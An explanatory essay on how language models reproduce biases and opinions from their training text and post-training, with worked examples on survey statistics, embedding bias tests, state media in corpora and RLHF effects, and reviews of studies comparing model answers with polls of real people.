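# How Language Models Mirror the Biases of Their Training Data, and What This Shows About Human Opinion

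## Language models, bias and opinion surveys: the basics

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and it learns the associations, prejudices and opinions in that writing along with grammar and facts. Developers usually regard this as a flaw and work to reduce it. Some researchers use it to measure attitudes. If a model repeats the attitudes in its training text, researchers can learn about those attitudes by questioning the model.

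*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report by OpenAI and outside researchers on the early text generator GPT-2, mentions in passing that biased outputs can help detect sentiments in training data. Wald and Pfahler built a method on this idea in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023). They trained copies of one model on posts from six online communities, then compared what the copies wrote about women, Muslims, poor people and other groups.

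Other researchers try to learn about the public at large by having a model answer survey questions in place of people, which is called silicon sampling. Recht (2026) says in *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, that there are hundreds of papers on it, and admits to being confused about why anyone thinks it is a good idea. Whether it is a good idea depends on how the model produces its answers and whose opinion they are supposed to represent.

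### From training text to answer

A model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the pollsters' professional body, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), points out that the model composes new text this way and does not look up stored passages.

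During training, the model predicts each next token in real text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token more probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. The standard penalty for giving the correct token a probability of *p* is −log *p*, so the penalty is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token.

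Suppose the words "People who live in big cities are" occur 100 times in the training text, followed by "busy" 50 times, "rude" 30 times and "lucky" 20 times. The average penalty is lowest, at about 1.03, when the model gives the three words probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the model instead gives "busy" 60 percent, "rude" 10 percent and "lucky" 30 percent, the penalty rises to about 1.19, because the kinder model predicts the text less accurately. Real sentences seldom repeat word for word, so a model has to generalize from similar ones, but training still rewards it for reproducing the prejudice as often as people wrote it down.

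A model with only this training is a base model. Three further things can change how it finishes the sentence about cities:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. After a few million posts from a farming forum, "rude" might come up much more often. Researchers who study a group this way call the result a community model.
- Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers and ratings from people or from other software. Ask an assistant what city people are like and it will probably answer that they vary a good deal.
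- Prompting leaves the parameters alone. The prompt is the text that the user gives the model, and all of it shifts the probabilities. "My uncle, who never left the farm, used to say that people who live in big cities are" invites a different ending from the opening line of a tourist brochure.

In silicon sampling, the prompt describes a person, called the persona, and the model answers as that person. Rothschild and colleagues attribute the answer to the user's prompt, patterns from a huge and not necessarily representative body of text, and post-training. Nobody can tell from the answer alone how much each of these contributed. For example, a model could give a bland reply about city people even if its training text were full of insults about them.

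### Three meanings of "bias"

People who write about language models use the word "bias" for at least three different things, and switching between them causes a lot of confusion in the field.

Representational bias is the unequal portrayal of comparable social groups. Wald and Pfahler call a model biased in this sense if its text about one group is on average more negative or more abusive than its text about a comparable group. Because this definition compares groups, it excludes a model that insults all groups equally but can include one that is generally polite. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, traces one such bias in machine translation to a probable imbalance in how many training sentences associated men and women with particular professions.

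Opinion lean is a tendency to favor one side of contested questions, whoever they concern. A model that favors stricter gun laws in 90 of 100 tries has a lean, even if it never disparages gun owners. Many people would consider that a fault in an assistant that millions consult, but 90 percent might be about right for a model standing in for the voters of a liberal city.

An estimate has statistical bias when it is consistently too high or too low. The bias is the average of the estimate over many repetitions, minus the true value. Suppose 52 percent of adults support a policy, and repeated synthetic polls give results between 58 and 62 percent, with an average of 60. The eight-point gap between the average and the true value is statistical bias, and the scatter around the average is random error. Collecting more synthetic answers will reduce the random error but not the bias.

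Pollsters who object to silicon sampling mostly have statistical bias in mind. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American polling organization Pew Research Center, finds that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Large errors aren't necessarily biased, since they could point in all directions, but *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also finds an error in a consistent direction, with synthetic respondents tending to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew, says in its *Q&A* on AI and polling that, across many studies, AI estimates stereotype groups, capture Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people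 disagree.

The distinction matters because a model used to measure a group's opinions should reproduce the group's prejudices without statistical bias. If the members of a forum despise bankers, a faithful model of that forum will write nastily about bankers, and this representational bias is evidence of the members' attitude. Training the model to be more pleasant would introduce statistical bias, because its estimates of that attitude would be consistently too mild.

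A model's bias can be hard to distinguish from errors in measuring it. Wald and Pfahler used software to score the sentiment of each generated text from −1 to +1. Before any fine-tuning, their model's texts averaged 0.427 on prompts about rich people and 0.007 on prompts about poor people. Some of this gap may reflect prejudice in the model, but an unknown part comes from the measurement, because the software scores the word "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, and the generated replies tend to repeat words from the prompt.

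Research on training text and on online communities mostly concerns representational bias, and also covers opinion lean when the communities are political. Research on post-training is largely about opinion lean. For synthetic polls, the main concern is statistical bias, and the other two matter as possible causes of it.

### What a survey measures

We can only call an estimate biased if we have something to compare it with, and for public opinion that is usually a survey of real people. A survey begins with a population, the people whose views the pollster wants to know. Different surveys define this population differently. For a survey in July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) defined it as everyone aged 18 or over who lives in the United States outside institutions. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, covers only citizens.

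Pollsters can't interview the whole population, so they draw a sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Pew Research Center, for example, picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and sends letters to them, so people cannot volunteer. Opt-in polls do accept volunteers, and each person's chance of taking part is unknown.

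The chances of being selected need not be equal. In the July survey, Pew selected every Asian American member of its standing panel to be sure of having enough of them to analyze. Weighting then corrects the totals. If a pollster selects members of one group at three times the usual rate, each of them counts for a third as much. Pollsters also use weights to adjust for people who never reply. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) rests on a survey that 87 percent of the invited panel members answered, but the response rate is 3 percent after counting everyone who had earlier declined to join the panel or had dropped out of it. Weighting can make the respondents match the population in age, sex, race and education, but it cannot guarantee that they think like people with the same characteristics who did not respond.

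The result for the whole population is the topline. A result for one part of it, such as Republicans or young adults, is a subgroup estimate. Both are subject to sampling error, because another random draw would have produced somewhat different people. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 people and an even split, the standard error is √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. About 95 samples in 100 will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, which gives the usual margin of error of plus or minus 3 points. Because precision grows only with the square root of the sample size, another 1,000 interviews would narrow the margin by less than one point. The margin is wider for subgroups. If the 1,000 people include 200 Hispanic adults, the margin for them is 6.9 points,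 according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023).

Weighting widens the margin of error further because some people's answers count for more than others'. The formula gives a margin of 1.4 points for Pew's 5,119 respondents, but Pew reports 1.6. The weighted survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750 people.

A poll's margin of error covers only sampling error. It does not account for people the survey could not reach, people who refused, or questions that people misunderstood. AAPOR's *Building trust through more realistic expectations* concludes that published margins therefore tend to be too small, and notes that the pollster Burns Roper once called the margin of error "meaningless—in fact, highly misleading". According to Kennedy at Pew Research Center, opt-in polls can also be wrong about young adults or rare beliefs and behaviors, even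 when they come close to probability polls on a question like presidential approval among all adults.

A synthetic poll has no sampling error in this sense. A company can generate 100,000 answers, put *n* = 100,000 into the formula and get a margin of 0.3 points, but the formula applies to random samples of a population, and the company hasn't sampled anyone. Rothschild and colleagues therefore avoid the phrase "synthetic sample". They describe the method as an estimate of what certain people would say, whereas a survey records people's actual answers.

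How much that difference matters depends on what polls are for. Recht asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. An election forecast has a definite target, the count of ballots, and a forecaster may use any model that gets near it without talking to any voters. "The share of people who would vote for this candidate today" is a much less definite quantity. Most opinion questions are less definite still, because no count will ever show who was right about, for example, the public's trust in scientists. For those questions, the best available check on a synthetic poll is a good poll of humans, which is subject to all the errors just described.

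### The text, its writers and the public

Surveys seek out respondents, while language models learn from text that people chose to write. That text can be evidence of the attitudes it expresses, the views of its writers, and the views of the public. A model may be an excellent guide to the attitudes in the text but a poor guide to public opinion.

People's writing is an imperfect record of their opinions because they joke, exaggerate, quote their opponents and keep some views to themselves. They also write in very unequal amounts. Social Media Today cites Pew data from 2019 in which 10 percent of Twitter's users had written about 80 percent of the tweets. On those figures, the average user in that 10 percent wrote 36 times as many tweets as the average user in the rest. A model that learns from raw tweets in effect gives the first user 36 times the weight of the second, which a pollster would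 have to justify. Wald and Pfahler say that their models reflect only the collective input of a community and support no judgment about its individual members.

Generalizing from writers to the public is harder, because most people write little or nothing online. In Britain, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 49 percent of adult social media users post, share or comment. The figure was 61 percent in 2024, though a change of method makes the trend uncertain. In the United States, 70 percent of social media users never or rarely post about political or social issues and only 9 percent often do, according to Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*. Pew also found that people with relatively moderate views in both parties are more reluctant to post, so those who stay silent are not a random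 sample.

Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, shows how much the politics of a site's posts can differ from the politics of its users. He used the American National Election Studies, which ask a probability sample of citizens how they voted, how often they post about politics, and how warmly they feel toward each party. Respondents with a wider gap between their feelings toward the two parties posted more. To estimate the politics of posts on X, formerly Twitter, Törnberg weighted each user by how often they posted. By this measure, Democratic voters led by roughly 45 points in 2020, but Republican voters were slightly ahead by 2024, a swing of about 50 points. The users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024; many Democrats had kept visiting the site but mostly stopped posting. Two models, one fine-tuned on political posts from 2020 and the other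 on posts from 2024, could well differ sharply in their opinions, but the difference would be very weak evidence that anyone in America had changed their mind.

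## How a body of text leaves its biases in a model

### Why prediction copies frequencies

Training rewards a model for repeating a prejudice about as often as people wrote it down, and a short calculation shows why. Take a corpus, or body of text, in which 100 sentences begin "Senator Vale is". Seventy of them end in "honest" and thirty in "corrupt". If the model gives "honest" a probability of *q* and "corrupt" the remainder, its average penalty is

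*L*(*q*) = −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the penalty reaches its lowest value of 0.61. The penalty is 0.69 when each ending has a probability of 50 percent, and 1.39 when "honest" has 99 percent. Training therefore pushes the probability of "honest" toward 70 percent from either side.

The same holds for any number of endings. If *p* stands for the frequencies in the corpus and *q* for the model's probabilities, the average penalty is

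−Σ *p* log *q* = −Σ *p* log *p* + Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*).

The first term on the right depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every ending.

These formulas have no term for whether Vale is honest or for how many people think so. One blogger may have written 60 of the 70 favorable sentences.

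The copying also depends on context. Suppose 60 of the sentences come from a supporters' website, where 57 are favorable, and 40 come from an opposition forum, where 13 are favorable. The penalty is lowest when the model gives "honest" a probability of 95 percent after text that resembles the website and about 33 percent after text that resembles the forum. The model therefore has a different proportion for each context rather than a single opinion of Vale, which is why a persona in the prompt can change its answers.

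The calculation gives the target of training. Real models only approach it, because they have to generalize from similar contexts and the mathematics does not determine which contexts count as similar. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models pick up real attitudes.

### Early evidence from word embeddings

The first convincing experiments used word embeddings, a now outdated technology. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm computes from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear near similar words get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each word has one fixed vector, so the trade and the surname "smith" share a vector. Current models instead compute a new vector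 each time a word appears, based on its context.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, whose journal version followed in 2017, adapted a psychological test to embeddings. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can. They are quicker when flowers go with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. The researchers replaced speed with cosines and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test. For a word *w* and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words *A* and unpleasant words *B*, the association is

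*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*.

If "rose" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.20. The test then compares two sets of target words, such as flowers *X* and insects *Y*:

*d* = [mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over all the words in *X* and *Y*.

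This effect size can't exceed 2. The researchers used the psychologists' word lists, minus some names that were too rare, and an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
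| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The numbers in the two columns can't be compared directly, because the "subjects" of the embedding test are words. The 1.81 for career and family therefore does not mean that the web is more sexist than the people who took the psychological test. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a later proof that the embedding test systematically overestimates bias, so the direction of the results is more trustworthy than their size.

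The embedding also contained accurate information. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the occupation word's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that occupation who were women. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The same procedure recovered both racial prejudice and labor statistics, and the vectors alone can't be used to tell them apart.

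Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) used this to study the past in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They took a separate embedding for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, measured whether each occupation's vector lay closer to words for women or words for men, and compared the result with census data. An occupation's score was related to its share of women in every decade. A given score also corresponded to about the same share of women whatever the decade, so scores from 1920 and 1980 can be compared.

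Garg and colleagues also tested whether the text reflected the actual workforce or people's ideas about it. In an embedding of recent news, people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was explained 66 percent of the variation in the jobs' gender associations. Actual workforce shares, tested separately, explained 41 percent. When both were included in one regression, only the ratings still mattered. The raters were online workers who may not represent Americans in general, but the result suggests that the embedding reflects stereotypes rather than the actual workforce.

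The adjectives closest to women also changed. In 1910 they included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and in 1990 "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". They changed most sharply around the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s. Garg and colleagues could check the adjectives against human ratings only from 1977 and 1990. The lack of earlier ratings makes the method attractive but its results hard to verify.

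Modern language models have a similar geometry. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by sitting US politicians to find a single direction among a model's internal vectors that separates Republican from Democratic text. This direction correctly orders a random pair of tweets, one from each party, about 94.5 percent of the time. When Tam suppressed or strengthened the component along this direction while the model was writing, the model's output shifted systematically. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the model uses the partisan information when it generates text.

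### Changing the text and measuring the shift

To show that a particular text causes a particular lean, researchers have to change the text and hold everything else fixed. Feng, Park and colleagues did this with two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They assembled six corpora of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news outlets and from the discussion site Reddit. After removing posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on each corpus. They then gave each copy the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that yields a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. Negative scores are liberal or left-wing.

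The copies' scores generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were far smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news articles moved them by 0.64 and 0.90. Training on more text, or repeating the same text more times, did not push the scores to the extremes. Copies fine-tuned on text from after Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017 mostly ended up farther from the center than copies fine-tuned on earlier text.

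The directions are convincing, but it's hard to know what a shift of 0.64 points amounts to. Feng and colleagues themselves list complaints that the test's scoring is unclear and its statements are vague. RoBERTa fills in a blank rather than writing answers, and the researchers compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". The corpora were also added late to a much larger body of training text, so small shifts don't show that partisan text would have had a small effect if the model had learned from it throughout training.

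In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with better comparisons. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 13b, which had been trained on little Chinese text, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random web pages. They then gave each copy the same English-language post-training. The web pages were a control to check whether Chinese text of any kind would make the model friendlier to the Chinese government.

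All three kinds of text made favorable answers more likely, but scripted news had the largest effect. After fine-tuning on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favorably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one fine-tuned on web pages answered yes. The model fine-tuned on unscripted state news described China as a hybrid, and the one fine-tuned on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Since the two kinds of news covered the same events, the difference in their effects must come largely from how the articles were written.

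### Comparing models with their training text

Fine-tuning experiments show how text can change a model, but not what was in the model's original training text. Commercial developers seldom publish that text, so researchers who want to study training text turn to open models.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from four collections that developers had used to train three base models. They had language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95 percent were neutral. Among the rest, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the imbalance was larger still in the post-training text. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier missed 41 percent of the left-leaning articles but only 25 percent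 of the right-leaning ones.

The researchers then measured support and opposition on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, in both the documents and the models. They tested the models with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each. The correlation between the documents' positions and the models' averaged 0.88, but for one base model, Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

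There are several reasons to be cautious about the average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation rests on eight points. It compares the pattern across issues, so a model could take every position twice as strongly as its corpus and still score 1. The base models also gave weak and inconsistent answers. Most importantly, the four collections are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have found an association and have not shown that changing the text would change the model in proportion.

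Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, added real people to the comparison. They used a survey about 32 US Supreme Court cases, each with at least 1,500 respondents, and asked eight models the same questions. To estimate which way the training text leaned, they searched five corpora for documents about each case and had a language model rate how much each document supported the Court's decision.

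The researchers had the exact training corpus for only two models, both versions of the open model OLMo, whose correlations with it were 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the models had no significant correlation with the public as a whole, with Democrats or with Republicans. The larger Llama 3 model was an exception, with a correlation of 0.48 with Democrats, but this was too close to its correlation of 0.53 with a stand-in for its training text to tell the two apart. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora.

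This is limited evidence against the idea that a model trained on the web will reflect public opinion by default. Even a correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60 percent of the variation unexplained, all eight models had been through post-training, and the searches depended on keywords.

### State media in the training text

Governments publish large amounts of free text that repeats the same phrases, so researchers can trace it more easily than most opinion. Waight and colleagues looked for passages from scripted news and an official study app in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set. They found them in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government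 or news site. Because other people had copied the state's wording, a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of it.

Waight and colleagues tested commercial models by giving them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models correctly completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that they had trained on this material. In a blind comparison, nine people also judged the models' answers to political questions about China, and they rated the answer to the Chinese version of a question more favorable 75.3 percent of the time.

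They found a similar pattern across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press was, the more answers in the local language favored the government compared with answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

The comparison between countries is the weakest part of the argument, because people under such governments may write more favorably about them for other reasons. Waight and colleagues concede that none of their studies is decisive alone and base their case on all of them together. The developer's choices further complicate the argument. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation of its answers, and that outsiders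 can hardly separate these influences.

### Why the copy is uneven

The 70 percent for Senator Vale is based on the assumption that the model trains on every sentence once. In practice, training leaves out some sentences and repeats others many times.

Raw web text is full of spam and fragments, so developers filter it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) distinguishes filters that specify what to remove, such as insults and profanity, from filters that specify what to keep, such as text similar to a set of "high-quality" sources. Suppose half of the 30 critical sentences about Vale contain swear words, and a toxicity filter deletes those 15. The training data now has 70 favorable sentences out of 85, so the target rises from 70 to 82 percent, even though nobody at the company had an opinion of Vale.

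Real filters have had similar side effects. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) summarizes research showing that the blocked-word list for C4, a popular web corpus, was more likely to remove text that mentioned marginalized groups. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a test of a common type of quality filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter favored articles from larger schools and from more urban, better-educated areas with more expensive houses. *Language Models* notes that the filters' scores do not correspond to whether a text is true or has won a Pulitzer Prize. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), some newer filters prompt a language model to judge the text, so an existing model's preferences help select the next model's training data.

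Filters may have less effect on the balance between left and right. Ceron and colleagues found that heavily and lightly curated collections leaned the same way on all eight policy issues and differed only in how strongly. That is reassuring about the political direction of a corpus, but it doesn't show whose dialect or experience was filtered out.

Repetition also changes the proportions. If 20 more websites reprint one of the critical sentences about Vale, the training data contains 70 favorable sentences out of 120, and the target falls to 58 percent. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state media from FineWeb, a large open training corpus. Its developers had removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Removing duplicates throughout would leave 58 million articles.

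Publishers can also withdraw their text. Li and colleagues studied English pages from state media, which they define broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The share of these pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Controlled outlets published more from 2016 on, but the researchers attribute the steep rise since 2024 to independent publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. The researchers also applied 2025 labels to every year, including a new label for the US agency that runs Voice of America. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

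State media can supply a much larger share of web pages in smaller languages. They account for 17.8 percent in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, but only 0.2 percent in Chinese, where there is far more text from other sources. (The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64 percent reported by Waight and colleagues partly because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites.) Some state media are independent, including all the outlets in Māori, where the share is 6.8 percent. Still, a model's answers in such a language may depend heavily on a few newsrooms, which makes them a doubtful guide to what its speakers think.

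Filtering training data cannot restore opinions that censorship kept off the web. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains why the model's developers gave Russian text special treatment. Russian law effectively makes it a crime to disagree publicly with the state on LGBT rights, for example, so web pages on the subject reflect legal pressure more than any consensus among Russians. The developers filter out propaganda, which is sensible if they want a decent assistant. Filtering is much less useful to a researcher who wants to know what Russians think, because the censored opinions are still missing.

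### When a model exaggerates

A model's output can be more biased than its training text even if its probabilities match that text exactly. One cause is how the program picks the next token. Many programs use a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model calls Senator Vale honest 70 percent of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 84 percent, and close to zero it is nearly 100 percent. Anyone who saw only these last outputs would conclude that the corpus contained only praise for the senator.

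A model's probabilities can also exaggerate the bias in its training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared OLMo with its training corpus on 220 occupations. The researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each occupation and counted words for men and women in the sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men, and women's share in the text was lower than in the actual workforce. The researchers then generated over three million texts with prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Women's share in the base model's texts was slightly lower than in the corpus. Changing the temperature and similar settings made little difference to the base model, so sharpened probabilities can't be the main explanation for this further drop.

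But part of this gap may come from how gender was counted. Thaler and colleagues counted individual words in the corpus, but in the model's output they counted whole texts and discarded any that mentioned both sexes. Suppose 80 percent of gendered words are male and each text contains two of them, chosen independently. Then 64 percent of texts have only male words and 4 percent have only female words. Once the mixed texts are discarded, 94 percent of the rest are male. Words within a real text are far from independent, so the distortion would be smaller, but still in the same direction as the reported amplification.

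Studies that compare models with the labor market instead of the training text have reached conflicting results. The Finnish models in *FinGPT* (2023) broadly reproduced the shares of men and women in Finnish occupations. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites work in which the jobs a model assigned to men and women were slightly less skewed than the real ones, but cautions that such results are sensitive to the prompt and the method. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, models were three to six times more likely to choose an occupation that fit the stereotype of a person's gender. Their choices were closer to people's perceptions of jobs than to official statistics, much as Garg and colleagues had found for embeddings, but were more skewed than either. A model that only matched people's perceptions would be wrong about the labor market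 but still useful for studying stereotypes, whereas one that exaggerates those perceptions makes people look more prejudiced than they are.

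## How post-training changes the opinions a model reflects

### From likely answers to preferred answers

A base model is working as intended when it calls city people rude as often as its training text does, but few companies would want to sell such a model as an assistant. Post-training changes these answers, usually in two stages.

In the first stage, people write good answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the model to predict them. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, so the model again copies frequencies, but from a much smaller corpus the developer commissioned. If nine in ten of the example answers about groups of people say that individuals vary, the model learns to say so about nine times in ten.

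In the second stage, the model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how well raters would like any given answer. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that answers with high scores become more probable. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

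Copying frequencies no longer pays at this stage, because a model earns the most reward by always giving the answer with the highest score. Developers usually hold it back with a penalty for departing from the earlier model. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and raters prefer the first with probability *s*. In the standard mathematical treatment, the best odds for the first answer are then

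new odds = old odds × (*s* / (1 − *s*))^(1/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that is evenly split on whether a city should ban cars from its center, and raters who prefer "yes" 60 percent of the time. With β at 1, the model ends up saying "yes" 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model says "yes" 98 percent of the time. A modest majority among the raters has become near unanimity in the model.

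It therefore matters who the raters are, and developers don't choose them the way a pollster chooses a sample. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) note in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that the raters OpenAI described for an early assistant were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian, with almost nobody aged 65 or over. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that Anthropic's raters were mainly North Americans who roughly matched the US census.

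Written rules can replace some human ratings. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles. For the model that Durmus and colleagues studied, some principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged perspectives from outside the United States. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes later training that rewards answers that better match written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal. Anthropic also puts instructions about political balance in the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation.

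### Whose opinions the early assistants reflected

Santurkar and colleagues were the first to compare models with the American public on a large scale. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter and compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups.

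Their alignment score takes the order of the options into account. It rests on the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of percentages into another, where moving all the answers by one option counts as 1. For a question with *N* options, the score is

1 − distance / (*N* − 1),

averaged over all questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

In a hypothetical poll, 40 percent of people trust scientists "a great deal", 30 percent "a fair amount", 20 percent "not much" and 10 percent "not at all". A model puts all its probability on "a great deal". To match the public, 30 percent of that probability would have to move one step, 20 percent two steps and 10 percent three steps, a distance of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. The largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. If the model had put everything on "not at all", the score would be 0.33.

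A model with no information about scientists or the public would score 0.83 by giving each option 25 percent. A model can therefore score well by spreading out its answers, even if it has learned nothing about opinion. This may be why ada, a small and weak base model from OpenAI, had the highest score for every ideological and income group.

No model matched the public well. Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the overall public than any model was, and most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models came closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes, and to Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to liberal, educated and well-off people, while AI21's post-trained model still resembled the base models. The scores for two of OpenAI's models show the pattern:

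| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

This result does not prove that post-training made models liberal, although people often cite it as proof. Post-training moved the model further from everybody than the base model was, including liberals, though the shift away from the very conservative was about twice as large as the shift away from liberals. The main reason is that the post-trained model typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option. For instance, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. Approval is the most common answer among liberals, but not all of them give it.

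The likeness between the model's opinions and the raters' backgrounds is suggestive, but Santurkar and colleagues warn against reading more into it because OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models. The two models in the table may also differ in ways other than their post-training.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether prompts could correct the mismatch by trying to steer models toward the views of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, included it in a short biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member. The gains were modest, even though the researchers counted only the method that worked best on each question. Most models moved closer to all the groups by about the same amount, so the groups they had represented worst were still the worst represented.

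All nine models are now obsolete. The study's lasting contributions are its questions and its score, which researchers still use on current models.

### Opinions across countries

Durmus and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to one of the company's assistants and compared its answers with those of people in each country. Their similarity measure, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, ignores the order of the answer options. By default, the assistant's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

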